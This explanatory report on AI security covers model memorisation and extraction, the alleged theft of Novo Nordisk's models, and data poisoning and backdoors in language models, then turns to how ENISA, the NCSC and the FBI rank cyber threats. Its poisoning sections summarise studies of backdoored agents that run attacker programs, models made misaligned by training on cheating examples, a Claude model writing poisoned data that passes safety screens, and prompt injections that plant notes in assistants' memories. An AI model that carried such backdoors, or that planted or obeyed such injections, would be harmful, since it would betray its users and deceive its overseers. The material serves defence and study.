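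Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured extraction in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They took passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from well-known books, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of the whole continuation is the product

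$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}.$$

For $P$ to exceed one half, the model has to give the correct token an average probability of about 98.6% over fifty consecutive tokens. No model could do that with ordinary prose it hadn't seen, so a high value is strong evidence of memorisation.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, passed that mark for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. This is probably because copies of and quotations from Harry Potter are all over the internet, so the same sentences appear many times in the training data.

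The 42% figure is not the share of the insurer's letters that could leak. Each letter appears once in the training set, although fine-tuning usually goes through the whole set several times. The company's standard wording appears in every letter, so the model would reproduce it most easily, but it isn't secret. A customer whose dispute produced forty letters is at greater risk than one who wrote in once. The method also requires the probabilities for each token, which someone with the weights can calculate. A person chatting with the insurer's assistant sees only its answers, and would have to try many prompts and guess which replies contained real text from the letters.

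Membership inference is harder against large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested one of the strongest known methods on models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. The method compares the target model with many reference models, some trained on the record in question and some not. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect attack 1.0. In practical settings the attack stayed below 0.7, and many of its classifications of individual records were so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss.

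That result is reassuring for large models trained once on an enormous amount of text, but less so for the insurer's model. It is trained repeatedly on only 30,000 letters, so each letter affects it more.

The best defence is to keep private facts out of the weights. The insurer could replace names, addresses and claim numbers with placeholders before fine-tuning, since the assistant only needs to learn how the company writes. It can look up customer details in the claims database. If the training data must include private details, developers can use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

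### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets an exact copy of the model, which runs without the owner's restrictions or logs. An intruder can reach the weights like any other file, through badly protected storage or a stolen token. Having the weights also makes the extraction attacks easier, because the thief can calculate every probability the model assigns and try as many prompts as they like. An outsider can also make an imitation of the model, more slowly, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

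Weights are large compared with most company files, but not large enough to protect them. Suppose that the insurer's model has 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each:

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 16 \text{ GB}.$$

Copying the model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 21 minutes. If the company limited the model's server to sending 1 GB a day, copying would take 16 days, giving someone a much better chance of noticing. The limit needn't disrupt normal work, because an assistant's written answers take up very little space.

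The largest recent claim of model theft concerns Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. On June 16, 2026, an extortion group called FulcrumSec claimed to have spent more than two months in the company's networks and stolen over a terabyte of data, according to The Straits Times' *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026). The group had demanded US$25 million without success. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports that the group listed 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's Hugging Face accounts, which made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes it claimed to have stolen. FulcrumSec released three of the models as samples, including one for chemistry and one for images of cells.

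FulcrumSec says it found secret keys that Novo Nordisk had left exposed in the code of two of its websites, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*. Novo Nordisk hasn't confirmed this. FulcrumSec's claim is unrelated to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Novo Nordisk confirmed in its *Incident update* that someone had accessed a limited number of internal systems and copied non-public data, including personal data. The data on trial patients included sex, year of birth and health information but no names. The company didn't mention AI models, so the claim that models were also stolen comes only from the group that was demanding money for them.

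Some evidence supports the group's claims. Thomas Willkan, who follows FulcrumSec for the security company Lab-1, told Reuters that its claims are usually genuine, although Reuters couldn't immediately verify the data. FulcrumSec later published what it described as the AI material, which Paubox reported as 30 models and 70 datasets, about 1.05 terabytes in all. The three samples could account for the difference from the original 33 models, but they don't explain the five missing datasets. Microscope images made up about half a terabyte, so model weights can't have been more than about half of the total. Outsiders can test whether the published files are working models, but only Novo Nordisk can say for certain whether they are its own.

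If FulcrumSec's account is right, limiting outgoing traffic from Novo Nordisk's network wouldn't have helped, because the models were on an outside service where downloading is normal. Scanning the websites' code for exposed keys might have stopped the theft at the start. Failing that, the company would have needed narrower permissions on its Hugging Face accounts and an alarm for unusually large downloads. The group claims that the company's security team noticed it on GitHub, a site for storing code, after about two weeks but never on Hugging Face. Backups wouldn't have reduced the pressure to pay, because FulcrumSec doesn't encrypt anything.

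Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* quotes an argument from the site Ransomnews that a stolen model, unlike a stolen customer database, keeps its value after it leaks. This is partly true, because a company can cancel a stolen password but can't change what a copied model can do. A rival that also obtained the training data and code could build on years of research.

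But the files are worth less to any one thief once everybody has them, and newer models will eventually overtake the stolen ones. A drug company would also take a serious legal risk by using them openly. FulcrumSec admitted that it didn't understand most of what the models could do. It looked for private buyers before publishing the files, and said it would rather publish them than let a Chinese laboratory buy a ten-year head start. Publication may be the worse outcome for the victim, because the victim can neither get the files back nor find out who is using them.

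## How can attackers corrupt the data an AI system relies on?

In data poisoning, an attacker alters data instead of only copying it, and the owner may go on using the system for months without noticing. An insurer's AI assistant, for example, might depend on the web pages used to train its foundation model, 30,000 claims letters used for fine-tuning, and the policy documents in its vector index. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing the foundation model, but an attacker usually needs access to the insurer's files, or to someone who supplies them, to change the letters or policy documents.

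### Backdoors

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and testers would notice that. A backdoor is harder to catch, because the model works normally until its input contains the trigger, such as a rare phrase. Suppose someone plants a backdoor that makes an insurer's model recommend payment whenever a letter contains a certain misspelt street name. The insurer could test the model on ten thousand ordinary letters and see nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the misspelling.

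### The 250-document study

A foundation model does most of its learning in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses enormous amounts of text from the public web. Researchers previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text to corrupt the model. Under that assumption, the attack would become harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text.

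Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and ran every combination three times.

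The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this by perplexity, which is usually defined as

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as unpredictable as a series of random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 for every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents weren't enough for any of them. For the largest model, the poison made up only a tiny share of the training text:

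$$\frac{420{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The share was 0.0035% for the smallest model, but the number of documents was the same. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

Anthropic describes the planted behaviour, producing gibberish, as low-stakes. Gibberish is easy to measure, and a user would notice it immediately. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team tested these models straight after pretraining, before the post-training that turns a model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the team continued training the model on clean text.

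The 250-document result is therefore specific to these models and this behaviour, and developers shouldn't assume that fewer documents are safe. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depended on its size and how far its training had progressed.

### Do harmful backdoors survive later training?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor with a much more dangerous effect. It made an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

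The backdoor survived the clean training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. A rare trigger, which the attacker would have to get into the agent's input, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest agent. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest), so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

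Neither study shows that an attacker can take over an agent with 250 web pages. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents, two thousand times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When they used 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They didn't test the more effective trigger with that few documents.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a mild preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect in post-training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million weights or more kept under 15%. This result may differ from Hu and colleagues' because the planted behaviours were of different kinds. Ordinary post-training includes many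 examples of fair comparison, but probably few that contradict a specific rule about a specific trigger.

### Getting poisoned text into pretraining data

An attacker can publish a page but can't make a developer train on it. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text that strangers add to other people's web pages as comments. They simulated the process on archived pages, so they didn't post anything on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove bad pages. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product:

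$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes that feasible. But the calculation assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and moderators would delete some of the posts, so the attacker would probably have to try more pages.

Deliberately corrupted data has also been found on the live web, mostly put there by protesters. Some website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages use tools that feed the collecting programs endless junk pages, or text and code with deliberate mistakes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. One junk page had also reached FineWeb, a cleaned-up dataset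 made from that archive. They then ran code from one of the tools through a public filtering process. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% of all the samples passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters evidently check whether text looks like code, but not whether the code is correct.

This confirms that deliberately false text can get into training data. Zhang and colleagues don't show that the text changed any model, and a single page in a dataset as large as FineWeb is unlikely to have done so.

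### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A company's fine-tuning data is much smaller and usually private. To poison the insurer's letters, an attacker would need an employee's account, write access to the shared folder, or a job at a contractor that prepares the examples. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how attackers could do this in practice much less than they have studied poisoning through the web.

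They did test its effect, by fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still behaved normally without the trigger. The insurer therefore can't count on having many honest letters to offset the effect of a few hundred bad ones.

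Adding clean data to poisoned data might make the poisoning worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned data that does almost nothing alone but creates a backdoor once someone adds clean data. In their main experiment, they told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

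The likely reason is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training connects the German habit with the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Ordinary chat doesn't involve number lists, so the habit never shows. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for it. Clarke and colleagues put this in a simple formula for the fraction $L$ of the habit that appears when the trigger is present:

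$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how hard it is to train the model to connect the habit with the task and with the trigger. If $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives $L \approx 0.76$. The researchers chose these values to illustrate the shape of the effect, so the near match with the experiment doesn't confirm the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why one model learned the habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

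The team found a weaker version of the effect with a harmful trait. They trained the model on examples of cheating at graded tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing. When the training set contained only those examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers would want. The figure rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the training set were clean examples. Under a normal instruction, the rate of misaligned answers hardly changed.

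These experiments used small models and data that the researchers had built for the purpose, and nobody has reported the effect in a real attack. The effect also depends on the clean data. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate back to zero, but the insurer's honest letters would very closely resemble the poisoned ones.

Clarke and colleagues' result means that testing a new batch of data on its own isn't enough. If a contractor delivers 2,000 letters, the insurer might fine-tune a test model on them alone, see nothing unusual and add them to the rest. It should also test the model trained on the full mixture, although even that test will miss a backdoor if nobody happens to use the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark one source's examples, such as a distinctive template, before mixing, but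 they haven't tested this. Screening the data for suspicious content can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a Claude model could, given enough attempts, write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned.

### Poisoned documents that a model looks up

An attacker can poison the vector index without changing the model, by editing a policy document or adding a new one to the folder that feeds the index. If the company also indexes claimants' letters, a claimant can add a document by sending a letter, without needing access to the folder.

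A false document in the system's data is hard to notice because the model itself still works correctly and would pass any test of its weights. Only questions that lead the system to retrieve that document get a wrong answer. The model may also cite the document as its source, which makes the answer look more trustworthy.

Microsoft (2026) documents real cases of companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button may cause a user's assistant to save a note, for example that the company's website is a trusted source, and consult that note in later conversations. The instruction is a prompt injection, and the saved note poisons the assistant's memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such attempts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. This figure doesn't measure how many assistants saved a note or gave different advice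 because of it.

The companies apparently wanted free advertising. Their method was much less sophisticated than a pretraining backdoor, but it needed no access to training data and could take effect in the user's next conversation.

### Has anyone poisoned data for ransom?

Some security writers describe data poisoning as a new form of ransomware, in which the attacker secretly corrupts a company's data and demands payment to reveal the changes. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* that Behnaz Karimi, who developed a tool for assessing how well AI systems would withstand ransomware, cited an April 2025 blog post as evidence that such attacks are happening. According to Poireault, the post, by Zoran Mitrovic, head of engineering at Kintra Health, detailed how ransomware groups had used data poisoning.

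A search found no incident that supports the claim, and Poireault's article names no victim, criminal group or ransom demand connected with poisoning. Karimi's other example is the alleged theft of Novo Nordisk's models, in which the attackers claimed to have copied files, not altered them. Cyber Security News' *Data Poisoning*, also from April 2025, calls poisoning the future of ransomware and supports this with imagined scenes such as rewritten patient histories. Such attacks may still have happened, since a victim who paid quietly might leave no public record. But ransomware groups usually name victims who refuse to pay, so at least one case would probably have become public by now.

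Poisoning is also an awkward way to extort money. A ransomware victim can see that its files are encrypted and can check that the key it bought works. A poisoner would have to reveal some of the changes to prove the damage, and the victim could never be sure that the list of changes it bought was complete. A bluff might work better, since an intruder who had changed nothing could claim to have altered 200 of the insurer's letters, and the insurer would struggle to disprove it without a record of the originals.

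### Why restoring a backup may not be enough

A ransomware victim knows roughly when the attack happened and can restore a copy from before it, but the date of a poisoning attack is less obvious. Suppose someone alters the insurer's letters in March, the company fine-tunes its model in April, and a handler notices strange recommendations in October. If the company keeps backups for 90 days, every backup of the letters contains the changes.

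Restoring a clean copy of the letters wouldn't repair the model, because it has already learned from the altered ones. The copy of the weights that the company made when the assistant went into service would have been enough after a ransomware attack, but it contains the backdoor too. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) notes that nobody currently knows how to effectively remove such behaviours from a deployed model after fine-tuning has taught them. More training on clean data weakened the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but the insurer couldn't check whether this had worked on its own model without knowing the trigger. It would be safer to go back to the foundation model and fine-tune it again on letters the company trusts.

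If the foundation model itself is poisoned, the insurer has no clean version to return to. Graf and colleagues write that fixing it may require retraining from scratch, which only the developer could do. The insurer could switch to another foundation model. The vector index is much easier to repair. The insurer deletes the false document and rebuilds the index, but it still has to find the letters it sent while the document was there.

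### Provenance records and file signatures

All of these repairs depend on knowing what changed and when. A provenance record lists where each file came from, who added or edited it, and which models have trained on it. With this record, the insurer could trace the strange recommendations to a batch of letters, find the last backup made before the batch arrived, and identify every model that needs retraining.

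The record should include a hash of each file, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so the company can check 30,000 letters against their recorded hashes in seconds. Hashes also help protect datasets that list web addresses and leave users to download the files. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that someone could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60. A program that checked the downloaded files against the original hashes would have rejected the replacements.

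An intruder who can edit the letters may also be able to edit a list of hashes in the same folder. A digital signature protects against this. The person who approves a file uses a private key to sign its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the file hasn't changed since. The private key has to be somewhere the intruder can't reach. An episode of TLP - The Digital Forensics Podcast on the data-security guidance that CISA and other agencies published in May 2025 lists this general kind of cryptographic verification as a practical measure.

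Signatures would probably help the insurer most with its policy documents. The insurer could set its serving software to accept a document as policy only if the policy team had signed it, which would keep out an altered clause or a claimant's letter written to look like policy.

But a signature doesn't show that a file was clean when someone signed it. A developer can unknowingly sign a foundation model that contains a backdoor, and a corrupt contractor can sign poisoned letters. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. They also warn that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. For the insurer, that could mean having a person approve any letter that promises a payment, which would limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody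 found it.

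## How do security agencies rank cyber threats?

The "top threat" in an official report may be the most frequent attack, the most damaging one or the one that costs victims the most money. DDoS attacks are by far the most common incidents in ENISA's figures for the EU, but the agency calls ransomware the most damaging threat. The UK's NCSC grades each incident by how badly it affects the country, whatever kind of attack caused it. The FBI adds up the losses that victims report, which are far lower for ransomware than for romance scams.

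### How ENISA builds its ranking

ENISA has published a threat landscape every year since 2013. Under its current method, analysts collect incident reports every day from security companies, public institutions, social media, researchers and notices of new software flaws (ENISA, 2025). Most of this material is public. To learn which ransomware is most common in the EU, for example, they read extortion groups' leak sites, search ENISA's own records and ask its partners. For each incident, they try to find out which countries and sectors it affected, how the attackers worked, what they wanted and what damage they did.

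The analysts then use the Admiralty system to grade what they have collected, with a letter for the reliability of the source (A to F) and a number for the credibility of the information (1 to 6). A report from a usually reliable security company would get B1 if other sources confirmed it. A boast from an unknown group on a new leak site might get F6, meaning that the analysts can't judge either the source or the claim. They also rate each event high, medium or low for its possible effect on the EU's resilience.

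The analysts use these grades to help decide which reports to pursue. But the published percentages are shares of incidents, so an attack that closed a hospital counts the same as one that slowed a website for ten minutes.

ENISA classifies incidents both by what happened and by the attacker's motive. A ransomware attack on the insurer would probably count as unauthorised access in the first list and as financially motivated in the second. Because the two lists describe the same incidents, it makes no sense to add a percentage from one to a percentage from the other.

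Analysts assess impact using structured techniques, such as looking for evidence that contradicts their working explanation, and what ENISA calls "unaided expert judgement", rather than a formula. National officials and industry groups also comment on the report before publication.

Boutemeur and colleagues separate ENISA's own assessments from what other sources reported by using words of estimative probability, which are fixed phrases such as "highly likely" that stand for stated ranges of probability. In 2024, for example, ransomware disrupted two German manufacturers, Medion and Arntz Optibelt. Because both companies operate internationally, ENISA judged it "highly likely" that the attacks also affected other EU countries. It judged it only "plausible" that a campaign by China-linked groups against manufacturers was partly meant to steal intellectual property.

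These phrases express how confident the analysts are and don't measure harm, so an effect described as highly likely can still be trivial. ENISA attaches no such phrase to its judgment that ransomware has the most impact, so readers can't tell how confident the analysts are in it.

### The 2025 and 2026 figures

The 2025 edition covers 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. DDoS attacks made up 76.7% of them and intrusions 17.8%. The 2026 edition covers 8,257 incidents from calendar 2025, according to *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026). DDoS attacks made up 51.3% of these and unauthorised access 39.5%.

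ENISA attributes 57.3% of the incidents in the 2026 edition to ideology, about 29% to money and 5.9% to espionage by state-linked groups. The ideological attacks come mainly from hacktivists, people who attack computer systems for a political cause. Most of their attacks are DDoS, which is why ideology and DDoS both rank first. In the 2025 edition, one pro-Russian group, NoName057(16), was behind about three quarters of hacktivist activity against EU manufacturers.

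DDoS seems to have declined between the two editions, but only its share fell. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives

$$0.767 \times 4{,}875 \approx 3{,}739 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.513 \times 8{,}257 \approx 4{,}236,$$

so ENISA recorded about 13% more DDoS attacks in the later period. The share fell because the number of other incidents grew about three and a half times, from roughly 1,140 to 4,020.

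Much of that growth probably reflects a change in what ENISA collects. Hinton (2026), in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*, notes that the agency widened the range of cybercrime it tracks to include data breaches and fraud. The two periods also overlap by six months. In 2025, "unauthorised access" made up only 0.4% of incidents and sat beside a much larger "intrusion" category, but in 2026 it became the main category for break-ins. The apparent hundredfold increase in unauthorised access is therefore not real.

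ENISA says the wider collection didn't substantially change its trends and rankings. DDoS does still rank first and break-ins second, but the percentages from before and after the change aren't comparable and shouldn't be plotted on one graph.

The large share of DDoS attacks also affects ENISA's ranking of sectors. Public administration ranks first in the 2026 edition with 31.8% of incidents, or about 2,630, but Pogorelec reports that 81.8% of these were DDoS attacks. Without them, public administration would have about 480 incidents. Business services, which ranks second, had about 700 incidents, including any DDoS attacks. Public administration could therefore lose first place if DDoS attacks were excluded, depending on how many of the incidents in business services were also DDoS.

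### Why ransomware ranks above DDoS

Most of the DDoS attacks ENISA records cause little disruption. Al Jundi's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns*, which reproduces ENISA's announcement of the 2025 edition, reports that 2% of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service. Hacktivism accounted for almost 80% of the 4,875 incidents, so fewer than 80 hacktivist incidents caused a disruption in a year. The typical target was an organisation's public website, and the attackers often mainly wanted attention.

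Ransomware was much rarer. In the 2025 edition, cybercrime made up 13.4% of incidents, and ransomware made up 81.1% of cybercrime:

$$4{,}875 \times 0.134 \times 0.811 \approx 530.$$

There were about seven DDoS attacks for every ransomware incident, so ransomware did more harm in total if the average incident did more than about seven times as much harm as the average DDoS attack. It could easily have done so, since nearly all hacktivist attacks disrupt nothing.

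Ransomware forced two German healthcare organisations to postpone medical procedures. Medion's computer systems and website were disrupted for a long time. In the 2026 edition, ENISA describes an attack on a Swedish IT supplier that affected about 200 municipalities and regional authorities. ENISA's percentages may count that attack as one incident, while brief floods of traffic against 200 town websites would count as 200.

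People who run essential services seem to agree with ENISA. Hinton reports that, in separate research cited by ENISA, representatives of organisations in highly critical sectors described DDoS as "noise" and worried mostly about ransomware. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on ENISA's incident counts. However, the research records people's worries, which news coverage of ransomware may have influenced.

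The ranking's main weakness is that ENISA has good information on the damage from only a small number of ransomware attacks. Boutemeur and colleagues write that few of the companies named by ransomware groups acknowledged an attack, and that very few cases came with a description of the operational damage. Some of the 530 may be false claims by criminals. ENISA therefore had to judge the harm from the well-documented cases, which are probably worse than average because serious disruption is hard to hide. If half of the claims were false, the average real attack would need to do about 14 times as much harm as a DDoS attack for ransomware to stay ahead, and it probably does.

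ENISA limits the verdict to the short term, possibly because of espionage. Stolen plans or diplomatic messages can do harm for years without stopping anyone's work. Researchers also tend to document espionage campaigns between six months and more than four years after they happen, so the 2026 edition may not include some of the most harmful incidents of 2025.

An individual company can reasonably rank the two differently. A bookmaker that takes most of its bets online in the hour before a match has more to fear from DDoS than a manufacturer whose website only shows a catalogue.

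### Where data breaches fit

Data breaches have no consistent place in ENISA's rankings because a breach can be either a kind of incident or the result of one. The 2025 edition defines a data breach as an incident in which someone accesses or discloses confidential data without authorisation.

The edition's overview treats data breaches as an outcome of intrusions, 68.6% of which (about 595) led to breaches that criminals offered for sale on forums. Its cybercrime chapter treats them as a category that made up 15.2% of cybercrime incidents, or about 99. Depending on which figure they use, a reader could conclude that data breaches were more common than ransomware or about a fifth as common.

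The numbers might differ because the cybercrime chapter counts ransomware attacks that also led to a leak only as ransomware. But according to the overview, only 2.8% of the advertised breaches were presented as a direct outcome of ransomware, while the cybercrime chapter describes its breaches as resulting from ransomware incidents. These statements are hard to reconcile, so neither number is a reliable count of data breaches in the EU.

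The 2026 edition gives data breaches their own part of the cybercrime chapter, alongside ransomware and fraud. The 2025 edition already included some breaches, so the addition Hinton describes was probably a wider search for them rather than an entirely new category. ENISA's headline figures don't include an overall share for breaches, but Pogorelec gives one for public administration. Breaches made up 38.4% of financially motivated incidents in that sector and ransomware claims made up 36%, so the two were about equally common there.

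A breach can also stop a service. In March 2025, an intruder copied data from Plus Service, which runs a platform for several Italian transport operators. Access to the platform was restricted during repairs, and one operator's ticketing systems were down for two days, affecting several thousand commuters. Someone compiling statistics could count this incident as a data breach, a supply-chain attack or a loss of availability.

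ENISA's older system had the same difficulty. The 2024 edition grouped incidents under seven "prime threats": ransomware, malware (malicious software in general), social engineering (tricking people, as in phishing), threats against data, threats against availability, information manipulation, and supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches victims through a supplier. Threats against availability, chiefly DDoS, ranked first, followed by ransomware and threats against data.

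That list was easy to remember, but it mixed tools, methods and targets. Ransomware is a type of malware, for example, and often arrives through social engineering. The theft of Salesloft Drift's access tokens in 2025 was both a supply-chain attack and a threat against data.

ENISA has since moved to chapters based mainly on who is attacking and why. *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* lists the 2026 edition's main categories as cybercrime, activity linked to states, foreign information manipulation, hacktivism and vulnerabilities. This arrangement makes it easier to see that DDoS and ransomware come from different people with different aims, but data theft is harder to follow. Criminals and spies both steal data, so a reader who wants the total has to look in both chapters.

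### How the NCSC grades incidents

NCSC staff review reports from victims and others, decide which describe incidents that need the agency's help, then grade those incidents by severity. Natilik's *NCSC Reports 130% Surge in Nationally Significant Cyber Incidents* describes a scale of six levels. The top level is a "national cyber emergency", and the next, Category 2, covers incidents with a serious impact on central government, essential services or a large part of the population.

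The scale measures harm to the country, which can be very different from harm to the victim. If ransomware destroyed the insurer's claims database, the company might close, but other insurers would take over its customers and the incident would probably get a low grade. An attack with the same ransomware could get a high grade if it hit a company that processes blood tests for hospitals. The type of attack doesn't determine the grade, so the scale can't show whether ransomware is generally a bigger threat than DDoS.

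In the year to August 2025, the NCSC received 1,727 reports, 429 of which became incidents that needed its support, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*. It judged 204 of these, or about four a week, to be nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. Comms Council UK's *NCSC publish Annual Review 2025* (2025) explains that an incident gets this label if it seriously affects public services or critical infrastructure, or harms the economy or a large part of the population.

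The NCSC graded 18 of the 204 nationally significant incidents as "highly significant", or Category 2. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* describes this as the highest level any incident reached that year, so there was no national emergency.

Press coverage gave two easily confused rates of increase. Nationally significant incidents rose by about 130%. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (Jarnecki, 2025) mentions a 50% rise, which applies only to the highly significant incidents and implies an increase from 12 to 18.

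With numbers that small, the 50% rise could easily be chance. If incidents happened independently and at a steady rate, the difference between two years would typically be around the square root of their sum:

$$\sqrt{12 + 18} \approx 5.5, \qquad \sqrt{89 + 204} \approx 17.$$

The rise of 6 in the highly significant group is about what chance would produce. The rise of 115 in the larger group is nearly seven times what chance would typically produce, so something must have changed. That could be the attacks, victims' willingness to report them or how staff apply the scale, and the counts don't distinguish between these. Incidents also aren't fully independent, since one flaw in a popular product can cause dozens in a week.

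NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026) is part of the agency's latest annual review, which covers September 2025 to August 2026. Every review covers the twelve months from September 1, so consecutive reviews don't overlap, whereas ENISA's last two editions do. This makes the NCSC's totals easier to compare from year to year, provided that it hasn't changed its thresholds. The "unprecedented rise" in incidents reported at the launch in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) was a forecast and doesn't come from these counts.

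### How the FBI counts complaints and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from people and companies, including how much they lost. Each year it publishes the number of complaints and the total losses for each type of crime, which gives one ranking by complaints and another by losses.

Phishing and spoofing (faking the sender of a message) drew the most complaints in 2025, with 191,561, according to IC3 (2026). Extortion was second with 89,129. Ransomware was far down the list with 3,611, close to data breaches with 3,963. IC3 separately counted 67,456 complaints about personal data breaches, where somebody's own information has leaked.

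Ranking the crimes by reported loss gives a different order. An IC3 brochure lists investment fraud first, at $8.6 billion, and business email compromise second, at $3 billion. In business email compromise, someone poses as a manager or supplier by email and gets a company to send money. Personal data breaches came fourth, at $1.3 billion, and data breaches eighth, at $435 million. Phishing ranks first by number but isn't among the ten costliest types, probably because a successful phishing message often leads to a bigger crime that IC3 records under another heading.

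Ransomware isn't among the ten either. A SecurityWeek article that Fixed Intel reposted puts the reported losses at just over $32 million. Dividing the losses by the complaints gives a rough average for each crime:

$$\frac{\$435\text{ million}}{3{,}963} \approx \$110{,}000 \text{ per data breach}, \qquad \frac{\$32\text{ million}}{3{,}611} \approx \$8{,}900 \text{ per ransomware attack}.$$

The ransomware average of $8,900 is too low to be the real cost. LunaLock demanded at least $50,000 from a website for commissioned art, and a company whose staff can't work for a week would lose far more than $8,900 in wages.

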